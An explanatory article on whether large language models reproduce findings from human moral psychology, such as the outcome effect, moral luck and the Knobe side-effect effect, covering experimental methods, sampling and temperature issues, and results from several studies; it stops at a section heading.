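# Do language models reproduce the effects found in human moral psychology?

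## The human experiments and how a language model is put through them

Moral psychology is the empirical study of how people make moral judgments, such as whom they blame, what they excuse, and what they think someone ought to have done. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants read a short story and answer a question about it. Since 2022, researchers have given the same stories and questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and compared their answers with those of the human participants. Whether the models reproduce the human findings depends a good deal on what counts as reproducing them and on the details of how researchers get the models to answer the questions.

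### The vignette experiment

A vignette is a short written scenario that a participant judges. The experimenter writes it in two or more versions, called conditions, that differ as little as possible. In a vignette that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment, that he wants only profit, and that the program should start. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. The other condition replaces "harm" with "help" and is otherwise identical. Participants say how much blame or praise the chairman deserves and whether he harmed or helped the environment intentionally.

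The reasoning is the same as in any controlled experiment. *Vignette Research Methodology*, a guide for healthcare researchers, describes changing some characteristics of a base story and keeping the others the same, to isolate the impact of the ones that changed. If the average answers to the harm and help versions differ by more than chance would produce, the changed word caused the difference. Finding out why usually takes more experiments, because harming the environment also breaks a norm and helping it does not. Researchers can vary several details at once, but the number of versions grows quickly. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making* gives an example in which one detail with two values and three details with four values each produce 128 vignettes.

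In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, an experiment on moral judgments about teamwork, gave each respondent one of its eight versions to avoid learning and contrast effects. In a within-subjects design, participants see several conditions and can compare them. The choice of design matters more in moral psychology than in most fields. For example, if two drivers are equally drunk and one hits a pedestrian, a participant has to read about both to notice that only luck separates them.

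Most studies of language models in this area test a handful of effects. People judge a harm more severely when the agent intended it than when it was an accident. They also tend to judge the same conduct more harshly when it happens to turn out badly. This outcome effect is the psychological side of what philosophers call the problem of moral luck. The chairman vignette produces the side-effect effect, or Knobe effect, in which people tend to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is harmful but not when it is helpful. Omission bias is a preference for inaction, or a milder judgment of harm caused by inaction, when acting would have the same consequences.

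Two more effects come from sacrificial dilemmas, scenarios in which harming one person would save several. People object more to a harm that brings about the rescue than to one that only accompanies it, a distinction central to the doctrine of double effect. They also object more to harm inflicted by personal force, meaning the agent's own muscles, as in pushing someone. Researchers also have to watch for the yes–no bias, a tendency to answer "no" (or "yes") whichever option that word stands for. A tendency to answer "no" can be mistaken for omission bias when "no" means "do nothing".

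### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write the probability of each token as $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ in *Large language model psychometrics*, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and computes again.

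Training happens in two phases. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of books, articles and websites. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a vignette and a question, it might produce an answer, or it might produce another exam question. Further training, called fine-tuning, makes the model follow instructions and suit users. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a base model must be able to simulate many different people to predict human writing, and that fine-tuning draws out and refines a single character, the Assistant, which then produces most of the model's output. They are unsure how complete this account is. Nearly all the moral experiments have tested fine-tuned models, which are the ones the public uses.

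A language model gives each candidate for the next token a score, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. At temperature $T$, if two tokens differ in score by $g$, the odds of picking the higher-scoring one over the other are $e^{g/T}$ to 1. With a gap of 2, the higher-scoring token is about 7 times as likely to be picked at temperature 1 and less than 3 times as likely at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the model should in principle always pick the highest-scoring token. But Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in models, describe a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts because of the way servers process requests in batches.

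### A model as participant

The procedure in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) is a good example. The researchers reran eight published studies: Knobe's chairman, others on deception, moral values, rule-breaking, consent and causation, and two on hindsight, one between-subjects and one within-subjects. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b, all released in 2023 and since superseded.

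The researchers began each run with a system message, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. In it they told the model that it was an artificial intelligence that reacts to vignettes on psychological scales, and that it should answer with only a number within the scale's range, without explaining its reasoning. They then gave it the vignette and question in the original study's wording. A script recorded the number and repeated the process until each model had given 100 responses for each study. These were divided among the study's conditions, so each of the 16 conditions in the causation study received about six responses per model. For the consent study, which had nine conditions, the researchers raised the number of responses to 200.

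When the original participants had answered a series of questions, the script kept the earlier questions and the model's answers in the context, the text the model uses to make its next prediction. This let the model take part in a within-subjects design. The script cleared this history before each new simulated participant. When people had seen many questions on one screen, the model answered them all at once with a list of numbers.

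Almeida and colleagues chose the temperatures partly by judgment, after a few trial runs. They wanted the models' answers to vary about as much as answers in a human population. Earlier GPT models had barely varied at the default of 1, so they set GPT-4 to 1.2 on a scale that runs to 2. They set the other three models to 0.85 or 0.95 on scales that end at 1. The same temperature does not have the same effect in different models, and Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the settings could explain some of the differences they found among the four.

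Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 often wrote paragraphs instead of numbers. A script tried to extract a rating from each, and the team dropped the answers it could not use. In the between-subjects hindsight study, 99 usable responses remained from GPT-4, 77 from Claude 2.1, 54 from Llama 2 and 28 from Gemini Pro. In the deception study, Llama 2 never kept to the format. Claude 2.1 gave no valid answer to any of the vignettes about sexual consent, which suggests that invalid answers cluster in particular topics. If they also cluster in particular conditions, the averages of the remaining answers are no longer comparable across conditions.

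Almeida and colleagues averaged the usable answers in each condition and correlated the model's averages with the human ones. They also compared how much the model's answers varied with how much the human answers did. Finally, they pooled the human and model data and reran the original statistical tests to see whether the changed detail had the same effect on humans and the model. The agreement varied widely from study to study.

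Researchers could not repeat this procedure exactly on many newer models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message in which the company's system rejects any temperature other than 1. OpenRouter, which relays requests to models from many companies, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as ignoring the setting. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so an instruction to return only a number no longer guarantees an answer without deliberation.

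### Why 100 answers are not 100 people

The 100 answers are independent only in the sense that each call starts from the same text and no answer influences the next. Together they measure quite precisely how one model, at one setting, responds to one wording. But they vary only through random sampling of the model's output, without the differences in upbringing, politics, attention and mood found among 100 people. They are therefore closer to one observation than to 100 as evidence of how people, or language models in general, judge.

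Sampling a model repeatedly often produces the same answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o short descriptions of imaginary respondents and asked it questions from American opinion surveys, 50 times for each pairing of respondent and question. In 57% of the pairings, the answer never changed. When they told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. On some tasks of this kind, the top two answers differed in score by more than 14. By the formula above, turning such a gap into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2.

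Fine-tuning seems to be a large part of the reason. In every family that Jang and colleagues compared, the base model came closer to the requested proportions than its fine-tuned version, though the base models were not reliable either. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found the same in three matched pairs of models that answered survey questions about the economy: the spread of the base models' answers was closer to that of people's answers. The fine-tuned models were generally better at stating directly what share of the public would choose each option. Researchers who want varied simulated participants would therefore do well to start from a base model, but the companies with the most capable models do not release the base versions.

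Statisticians call it pseudoreplication to count repeated measurements of one thing as separate cases. When answers come in clusters, the standard correction is to divide the number of answers by the design effect, $1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$, where $\bar{n}$ is the average cluster size and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers within a cluster. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses from 350 prompts, about 25 responses to each. With a correlation of 0.171, the design effect is 5.15, so the 8,830 responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The error margins should therefore be about 2.3 times wider than they would be if all the responses were treated as independent.

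More calls do not help much with this. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which increasing the repeats from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes an attempt to replace survey respondents with simulated ones. The researchers dropped a planned pool of 10,000, partly because a larger pool "does not introduce genuine unobserved variance". The same budget is probably better spent on different vignettes, wordings and models.

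### Five things that reproducing an effect can mean

In an invented example, people rate a careless driver's blame on a seven-point scale. The average is 5 if someone gets hurt and 4 if nobody does. The standard deviation, the typical distance of an answer from the average, is 1.5 in both conditions. A researcher gives a model the vignette and reports that the model reproduces the outcome effect.

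In the weakest sense, a model reproduces a human effect if its answers differ in the same direction, so that its average rating is also higher when someone gets hurt. A gap of a tenth of a point would qualify, and it would be statistically significant if the model's answers hardly varied.

A stronger claim is that the difference is the same size. Psychologists usually express size as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. For the human averages of 5 and 4, with a standard deviation of 1.5, d is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. If the model's averages are also 5 and 4 but its standard deviation is only 0.25, its d is 4, six times the human value, even though the gap in points is the same. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports an extreme case from simulations run on Claude Opus 5.5. All 513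 simulated participants in one condition chose the target option, compared with 1 of 539 in the other, which gives a d of 32.4. That value does not measure how strongly the model "feels" the difference.

Researchers also need to compare the spread of human and model answers. An average of 4 can come from a population that agrees on 4 or from one split between 1 and 7, an important difference for a moral question. Fine-tuned models' answers tend to cluster as in the first case, a tendency known as narrowed spread.

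A model can also be tested on interactions and on relations among measures. An interaction is an effect whose strength or direction depends on some other detail. For instance, breaking a rule makes people see someone as more of a cause when the outcome needed two people's actions, but less of one when either action would have been enough. A model could reproduce the first effect and miss the second. Relations among measures concern which answers go together, such as whether participants who see more malice in an act also think worse of the person. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) treat three problems as separate, each needing its own test: forecasting an average effect, matching an individual's answers, and representing the relationships among psychological measures.

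The most demanding sense requires that the same process produce the answers in people and models. Almeida and colleagues allow that a brain and a computer might work completely differently at the physical level and still follow the same abstract logic from story to verdict. One proposed explanation of the causation findings is that people imagine what would have happened had nobody broken the rule. Matching averages cannot show that a model does anything similar. A model that had memorized the published results, a form of contamination, could match people in the other four senses without making any judgment about the story.

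*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing evidence in a similar way, from the direction and significance of effects, through their size and the distribution of answers, to comparisons of models' internal activity with brain scans. The paper focuses on using models in place of human participants, which would make experiments cheap and nearly instant. The spread of answers and interaction effects matter a great deal for that purpose, and Hullman and colleagues argue that a model's agreement with humans on the studies already checked cannot rule out systematic error on the next one. For research meant to confirm a hypothesis, they prefer to also collect some human answers and use them to correct the model's.

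People also ask models for moral advice, and for this purpose a close match with human judgment may be a fault. If it is a mistake to blame a driver more for bad luck, a model that reproduces the outcome effect passes that mistake on to the people it advises. Almeida and colleagues make this point about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue good aims. They argue that a system perfectly aligned with misguided intuitions could also be dangerous. Other researchers, including Ye and colleagues, use psychologists' methods to study the models for their own sake. For them, learning that a model lacks a human effect is as useful as learning that it has one, provided the experiment can distinguish the two cases.

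## Intention, outcome and luck in judgments of blame

Suppose a woman stirs white powder into a friend's coffee. The powder is either sugar or poison, and her belief about which may be right or wrong, so there are four cases. If she believes it is poison, she either poisons her friend on purpose (successful harm) or tries to but uses sugar by mistake (attempted harm). If she believes it is sugar, she either poisons her friend by mistake (accidental harm) or just sweetens the coffee (no harm).

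*The neural basis of the interaction* (Young, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) used this two-by-two design in a brain-scanning experiment. The right temporo-parietal junction, an area involved in working out what other people believe, responded most strongly to attempted harm, where participants condemned someone even though nobody got hurt. *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* reviews research in which people find attempted harm more blameworthy and less permissible than accidental harm, although judging by outcome alone would reverse that ranking.

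The effect of an outcome on people's moral judgments depends on which judgment they are asked to make. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) compared the effects of what agents wanted, believed and caused. Ratings of an act's wrongness depended mainly on the agent's state of mind, while judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether the agent had caused harm. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026), a review of this research, describes the wrongness ratings as largely unaffected by whether the harm occurred or how bad it was. A researcher who asks a model only about wrongness could therefore miss an outcome effect that a question about punishment would reveal.

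Cushman also found a case in which a worse outcome reduces blame. When someone tries to cause a harm and fails, people blame and punish them less if the same harm then happens through an unrelated cause than if no harm follows. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay* describes the explanation, known as blame blocking, in which people hold the unrelated cause responsible for the harm and give less weight to the agent's guilty intention. This would be a demanding test for a language model, because a model that simply associated bad outcomes with blame would show the opposite effect.

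### Moral luck and estimates of risk

*No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) introduces the problem of moral luck with two drunk drivers. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies, while John gets home without incident. Philosophers have generally assumed that people find Sally more blameworthy than John. But people also tend to accept that we are morally responsible only for what we control, and neither driver controlled whether a child would be in the road. That principle implies that Sally and John are equally to blame. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made the conflict famous, and the most popular solution among philosophers is to deny that Sally is more to blame.

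Kneer and Machery tested whether people blame someone more when the same conduct happens to end badly. In their main vignette, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside the bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. She comes back to find him either drowned or standing where she left him. Participants who read only one ending rated the unlucky mother more harshly, with effects of 0.39 for blame, 0.44 for wrongness and 0.79 for punishment. When other participants read both endings, the effects fell to 0.24, 0.16 and 0.47. Most of these participants gave the two mothers identical ratings (87% for blame, 89% for wrongness and 64% for punishment). The remaining effect on blame came from the other 13%.

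These results differ from Cushman's on blame. In Kneer and Machery's data, judgments of blame resembled judgments of wrongness much more than judgments of punishment. The difference may come from how the questions were worded. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, point out that Cushman asked about "blame", while the studies that disagree asked how "blameworthy" the agent was.

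Kneer and Machery propose that hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate in retrospect how likely an event was, explains why the outcome affects people who read only one ending. On their account, a bad outcome makes the accident look more likely, which makes the agent look more negligent and so more to blame. Participants who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read that he did not. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have recognized the danger, though participants did not think the unlucky mother knew or believed any more about the danger than the lucky one. The account fits punishment less well, since the outcome also seemed to affect punishment directly.

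The participants in that experiment gave their moral verdict before they estimated the probability, so some may have raised the estimate to justify the verdict. Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments give better evidence. Their vignette concerns Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has taken precautions in previous years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on refurbishing the workers' kitchens. In the neutral ending, the river stays low. In the bad ending, an unexpected downpour floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

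Participants estimated the objective probability of a flood and judged whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to expect none, which Kneer and Skoczeń treat as a measure of subjective probability. They also judged whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she should have been (negligence), how blameworthy she was, and how much punishment she deserved. Among people who read only one ending, the effect of the outcome was 0.61 for negligence, 0.70 for blame and 1.18 for punishment.

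In another version, both groups also read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The ending then had no significant effect on negligence or on either probability rating. Its effect on blame fell to 0.38, and its effect on punishment fell to 0.63. Since the researchers changed only the information about risk, this is good evidence that estimates of risk cause much of the outcome effect.

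### What a comparison of both endings can reveal

Kneer and Skoczeń also had people read about two farmers side by side, one with each ending. The effect of the outcome fell to 0.49 for blame and 0.63 for punishment, and was small for the other four ratings. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that people don't really think the outcome is relevant to the risk, because their estimates of risk depend on the outcome when they see one ending but hardly at all when they compare two. On this view, the effect in the one-ending experiment is a bias.

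The argument is not conclusive. A flood is some evidence that a flood was likely, so a reasonable person who reads only the bad ending might give a higher estimate. But someone who reads about two farms in the same situation, one flooded and one dry, has the same evidence about both and should give both the same estimate. A reasonable person would therefore give equal ratings too. Nobes (2023) also found that the outcome affects blame mainly through perceived negligence, but left open whether hindsight bias or rational updating better explains this.

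The comparison is more useful for testing whether the outcome itself matters. If a participant judges that the two farmers took the same risk and were equally negligent, but still wants to punish one of them more, a difference in estimated risk cannot be the reason. An experiment that shows each participant only one ending can't separate the effect of harm from the effect of perceived risk as directly, because the ending changes both. Researchers can run both kinds of experiment on a language model, and its answers may match people's in one but not the other.

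### The flood vignette with four language models

Almeida and colleagues ran the one-ending experiment on their four models from 2023, using a version in which participants estimate the probabilities before they learn the ending and then make all six ratings. Among people, the largest effect in this version was 0.83, for punishment. In GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the ending significantly affected all six ratings. The significant effects across the four models ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. For negligence, the effect was 0.46 in people and 5.77 in Claude 2.1. The models' effects were larger partly because their answers varied only about half as much as people's.

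Gemini Pro's 72 invalid answers make its results hard to interpret. With only about 14 valid answers for each ending, an effect had to reach about 0.78 to be statistically significant, and most of the human effects were smaller than that. The ending had very large effects on Gemini's two probability ratings (3.00 and 2.70) but no significant effect on recklessness, negligence, blame or punishment. If the valid answers are meaningful, Gemini's estimates of risk had little influence on its judgments of negligence, unlike people's. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the model may not have been responding to the questions properly.

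Llama 2's results also call for caution, because its early probability estimates differed between the two conditions, with an effect of 0.60, before it had received either ending. Both groups of runs had started from identical text. The difference in estimates may be due to chance, or to the loss of 46 invalid answers if the runs that failed after one ending differed from those that failed after the other.

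In the second experiment, the models received both endings and rated both farmers, without making any early estimates. The four models now differed considerably.

| | Usable answers | Probability, recklessness and negligence | Blame and punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | Small effects or none | 0.49 and 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 99 | No significant effects | Large effects |
| Claude 2.1 | 86 | None on objective probability; 1.73 to 1.92 on the others | 6.37 and 5.62, up from 4.47 and 2.86 with one ending |
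| Llama 2 | 90 | Larger than with one ending, except subjective probability | Larger than with one ending |
| Gemini Pro | 27 | No significant effects | No significant effects |

GPT-4's average ratings look the most human in this table. It rated the two farmers about equally on risk and negligence but assigned more blame and punishment to the unlucky one. The individual ratings were distributed differently, however. More than 60% of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants gave the two farmers exactly the same blame rating, rejecting moral luck, so a minority produced the average difference. GPT-4's test statistics for blame and punishment were above 35, which is very unlikely with 99 runs unless nearly every run judged the unlucky farmer more harshly.

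It is also unclear whether GPT-4 estimated the risk at all. In every run, it gave the objective probability of a flood as 50% for both farmers, which is both the midpoint of the scale and the share of farms in the prompt that flooded. If it was defaulting to 50%, its answers would show no outcome effect even if it is prone to the bias when it does estimate a risk.

Claude 2.1 partly matched the human pattern. The effects of outcome on its ratings of subjective probability, recklessness and negligence fell from above 5 to below 2 when it received both endings, but were still several times larger than the human effects. The effects on its ratings of blame and punishment grew, as did most of Llama 2's effects. This may be because asking for ratings of two stories that differ in a single detail suggests that the detail ought to matter. People can pick up the same hint, but most evidently decided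 that luck should not affect blame.

The second experiment used two endings instead of one, and it also left out the early estimates. Kneer and Skoczeń found that early estimates had no significant influence on people's outcome effects, but Almeida and colleagues did not check this for the models. The model results also come from a single story. Kneer and Skoczeń repeated their whole series with a driver who speeds through an intersection and got similar results. Running that vignette on the models would have helped to show whether the contrast between GPT-4 and Llama 2 was general or came from something in the story about Ms. Russel.

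### Human drivers and driverless cars

Another way to study blame for bad luck is to keep the accident the same and change who causes it. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran two sets of experiments in which people had judged machines more harshly than human drivers for the same harm. They collected answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website in 2023.

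In the first set, from China, a partly automated car kills a pedestrian, and a news report attributes the crash to either the human driver or the automated system. On a ten-point scale, the original participants rated blame at 7.92 for the system and its manufacturer and 7.42 for the human driver, an effect size of 0.27. GPT-4's ratings were 9.01 and 8.30, an effect size of 0.99. GPT-3.5's ratings did not differ significantly.

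The second set, from the United States, used accidents that the driver did not cause, such as one that begins with a falling tree. Both GPT-4 and the American participants rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than the same action by a human driver. The participants also rated the car's action as more intentional and the car as more responsible, whereas GPT-4 rated the action as less intentional overall and, in the two falling-tree scenarios, the car as less responsible. GPT-3.5 rated the car as less responsible in all four scenarios. According to the models' explanations, cars follow programmed algorithms and have no intentions, and developers and operators share the responsibility.

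One proposed explanation for people's harsher judgments of the machine is that they see its behavior as more intentional. That can't explain GPT-4's harsher ratings, because GPT-4 rated the machine's behavior as less intentional.

Chu and colleagues also wrote a new scenario, to make it less likely that the models had learned the answers in training. In it, a car suddenly changes lanes, and a driver or a fully automated vehicle swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. They collected answers from 259 people in China and from both models in the same month.

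| | Blame for the machine | Blame for the human driver | Difference in points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

GPT-3.5 showed a smaller difference in points than people did between blame for the machine and blame for the human driver, but its difference was more than twice as large in standardized terms because its answers varied so little. GPT-4's difference was larger than people's on both measures, mostly because it blamed the human driver less than people did. It blamed the machine almost exactly as much.

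In the Chinese rerun and the new scenario, the question about the machine also included its manufacturer, so some of the extra blame may be for a company that could have built a safer car. In the American scenarios, participants were asked about the car alone and gave it lower responsibility ratings. Chu and colleagues leave open whether the harsher judgments are a prejudice. It may be reasonable to expect more of a new technology than of a human driver with limited reflexes.

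### Negligence, hindsight and accidents in newer models

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tested newer language models on the "reasonable person" standard, which courts use to decide whether someone was negligent. Under the Hand formula, an economic test, people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Ordinary people pay more attention to whether others normally take the precaution. The models did the same, and were even more sensitive to these social norms than the human participants. They were much less accurate at reproducing people's exact ratings. Economic considerations also affected the models' judgments, an effect that appeared in people only as a statistical trend.

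In the studies of drivers in *They should have known better*, most participants assigned severe punishment when, and only when, the driver had been negligent and the outcome was bad. A model could be sensitive to negligence and to outcome separately without reproducing this pattern, so a good rerun of the studies on models would have to vary both.

Other work studies hindsight bias without asking about blame. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compares a model's estimate before it sees an outcome with its attempt to reconstruct that estimate afterwards, with and without an instruction to ignore the outcome. Unlike in the flood experiment, rational updating can't justify a shift toward the outcome, because the model is asked for the estimate it would have given without that information. The instruction to ignore the outcome resembles what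 courts ask of jurors. But leaving information out of a prompt is more reliable than telling a model to ignore it, and is far easier than keeping it from a person who already knows what happened.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked human participants and models whether patients who had contributed to their own illness were responsible for the harmful behavior, for the disease, and for being deprived of treatment. People and models did not differ significantly on the behavior. Models that reason before answering also stayed close to people on the disease and the loss of treatment. Models without such reasoning assigned less responsibility for both, and the two kinds of model differed most on the loss of treatment. A model can therefore agree with people about responsibility for an act but disagree about responsibility for its consequences. The two kinds of model may also differ in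 other ways, so this comparison cannot show that reasoning caused the difference between them.

The appropriate verdict on an accident is often that nobody is to blame, and models do not give that verdict reliably. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 on stories told by one of the people involved, then altered the stories and recorded how often the verdicts changed. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that the other person was at fault. Models blamed the narrator more when the narrator added self-critical remarks, and self-justifying remarks tended to have the same effect. A result about accidental harm from one version of one vignette is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats accidents in general.

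### A flaw in the intention and outcome vignettes

Young and colleagues' vignettes are an obvious choice for testing models on intention and outcome together. *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand other minds, uses scenarios based on them but refocuses the questions on that ability, so it does not repeat the experiment on moral judgment. Anyone who wants to repeat that experiment with models will face a problem in the vignettes themselves.

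The agent does something harmful in some of the stories and fails to prevent a harm in others, so omission bias can affect the ratings. Tahamata and Tseng (2025), in *Pattern of omission bias across various measures of moral judgement*, reanalyzed data from two published studies and separated the stories about actions from those about omissions. This difference significantly affected participants' explicit moral ratings, an effect that earlier studies using the stories had not reported. The effect did not appear in an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words or pictures.

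If a researcher uses every story in all four versions, mixing actions and omissions does not create a false effect of intention, because each version contains the same share of omissions. The mixture can still distort a comparison between people and a model. If a model were especially lenient toward people who cause accidental harm by failing to act, it would assign less blame for accidents on average than people do, and the researcher could mistake this for greater attention to innocent intentions. The risk is greater if the rerun uses only a few of the stories or puts different stories in different conditions. The researcher could avoid the problem without writing new stories by labeling each one as an action or an omission and comparing people with the model separately for each kind.

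## Whether harmful side effects are called intentional

In Knobe's 2003 chairman experiment, participants judge for themselves whether an effect was intentional, whereas in the story of the powder and the coffee, the experimenter specifies what the woman intends. Participants read that the chairman wanted profit, foresaw the effect on the environment and didn't care about it. Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park, 39 of whom read a version in which the environment was harmed and 39 a version in which it was helped. In the harm version, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% in the help version said that he helped it intentionally. People also blamed him for the harm much more than they praised him for the help.

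Knobe found a similar gap, 77% to 30%, with a story about a lieutenant whose order either puts soldiers in the line of fire or takes them out of it, an effect he doesn't care about. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems simulate the participants in published studies, includes both experiments, so it tests whether a model shows the effect in both stories.

The most precise human figures come from *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), which gave a shortened chairman vignette to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm version, 90.5% called the side effect intentional, compared with 7.5% in the help version, a wider gap than in nearly all earlier studies. On a scale from 1 to 6, average blame was 5.18 and average praise 2.44. The gap was narrower among first-generation immigrants and wider among managers. A Persian-language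 replication study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, gave 16 scenarios to 416 Iranian students and did not find the asymmetry in any scenario. A model without the effect would therefore differ from most of the populations tested, but perhaps not all.

### Is the effect a mistake?

On one reading, the effect is a bias. Whether someone did something intentionally depends on what was in their mind, and the chairman had the same aim in both versions. If he didn't intentionally help the environment, he didn't intentionally harm it either, and people who say he did are misapplying a non-moral concept. *The Dual Process model*, a study of how mental load affects these judgments, takes this view and calls the usual answer to the harm version not logical.

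Knobe thinks the ordinary concept of intentional action is partly moral. In his view, people have to consider whether the side effect was good or bad to apply the concept correctly, so the two versions call for different answers.

One version of the bias account holds that people call the harm intentional because it upsets them and makes them want to blame the chairman. Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, found partial support for this. The worse people felt about a harmful side effect, the more intentional they rated it. Their emotions did not predict their ratings of helpful side effects, which depended on how common they thought the behavior was. In another vignette, a plan will turn a product yellow, and the chairman doesn't care about the color. People rated the color change as more intentional than helping the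 environment, although they felt little emotion about it. So the effect seems to arise partly because people are reluctant to give the chairman credit, as well as eager to blame him. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* rejects the emotional explanation altogether.

People may also call the harm intentional without believing it was, because "no" would sound like an excuse. In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler asked 67 people to rank four statements. One was that the chairman harmed the environment knowingly and deserved blame, but did not harm it intentionally. Anyone who only wanted to condemn him could have ranked that statement first, but just 21% did. The statement that he acted intentionally and knowingly and deserved blame came first for 52%.

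That is good evidence that many people do mean "intentionally", but it doesn't show that their concept of intentional action is a moral one. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, points out that indifference to a harm suggests a worse attitude than indifference to a benefit, because people expect others to prevent harm. When researchers changed the story so that the harming executive welcomed the side effect less and the helping executive welcomed it more, people judged the harm and the benefit equally intentional. The review also describes experiments in which people who could say that the executive acted "knowingly" rarely chose "intentionally" for either version.

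The dispute is still open, and how to interpret a model that shows the effect depends on it. If the effect is a bias, the model has copied an error. If the concept of intentional action is partly moral, the model has learned what people mean by a common word, and removing the effect would make it misunderstand them. The bias reading is more worrying in law, where intention helps determine how serious a crime is. Ngo and colleagues note that the reasoning risks being circular if the seriousness of the result has already influenced the judgment of intention.

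### The chairman and the models of 2023

An early rerun, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), found that GPT-3.5 gave the chairman the highest level of blame in every run of the harm version and the highest level of praise in 516 of 520 runs of the help version. People also blame him heavily for the harm, but they do not praise him as strongly for the help. GPT-3.5 apparently treated helping the environment as praiseworthy even though the chairman was indifferent to it. The answers varied too little for the researchers to run their planned analysis.

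Almeida and colleagues ran each version about 50 times on each of their four models. As in the human study, each model first rated blame or praise and then answered yes or no about intention. All four showed the side-effect effect. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro called the harm intentional in every run and the help intentional in none.

Llama 2 was less consistent than the other three models. Cramér's V, a measure of association, is 0 if the version makes no difference to the answer and 1 if it determines the answer. It was 0.39 for Llama 2 and 1 for the others, while Knobe's original percentages give about 0.59. All four models showed the effect in the same direction as people, but it was larger than in Knobe's original results for three models and smaller for Llama 2.

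The small number of runs does not by itself explain the uniform answers. A model that called the help intentional 7.5% of the time, as the German sample did, would have only about a 2% chance of never doing so in 50 runs. The uniformity is an extreme case of narrowed spread, and it also rules out a comparison that researchers can make with people. Germans who called the harm intentional gave the chairman an average blame rating of 5.34, while those who said it was not intentional gave him 3.70. If a model always gives the same answer about intention, researchers cannot test whether its blame ratings vary with that answer.

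The ratings of blame and praise were less uniform. Every model gave more blame for the harm than praise for the help, as people do, with effect sizes from 1.58 to 11.06. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave more blame and more praise than people did. Claude 2.1 distinguished less between the two versions than people or the other models did, even though its answers about intention were all-or-nothing. It rated praise at 3 out of 6 in every run. Its average blame rating is less reliable because the 12 unusable answers all came from the harm version, where they made up about a quarter of the runs. On average, the models' ratings varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.30 for blame, compared with 1.32 for people, and 0.77 for praise, compared with 1.41. However, Gemini Pro's praise ratings varied more than people's.

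### Eighty scenarios, before and after fine-tuning

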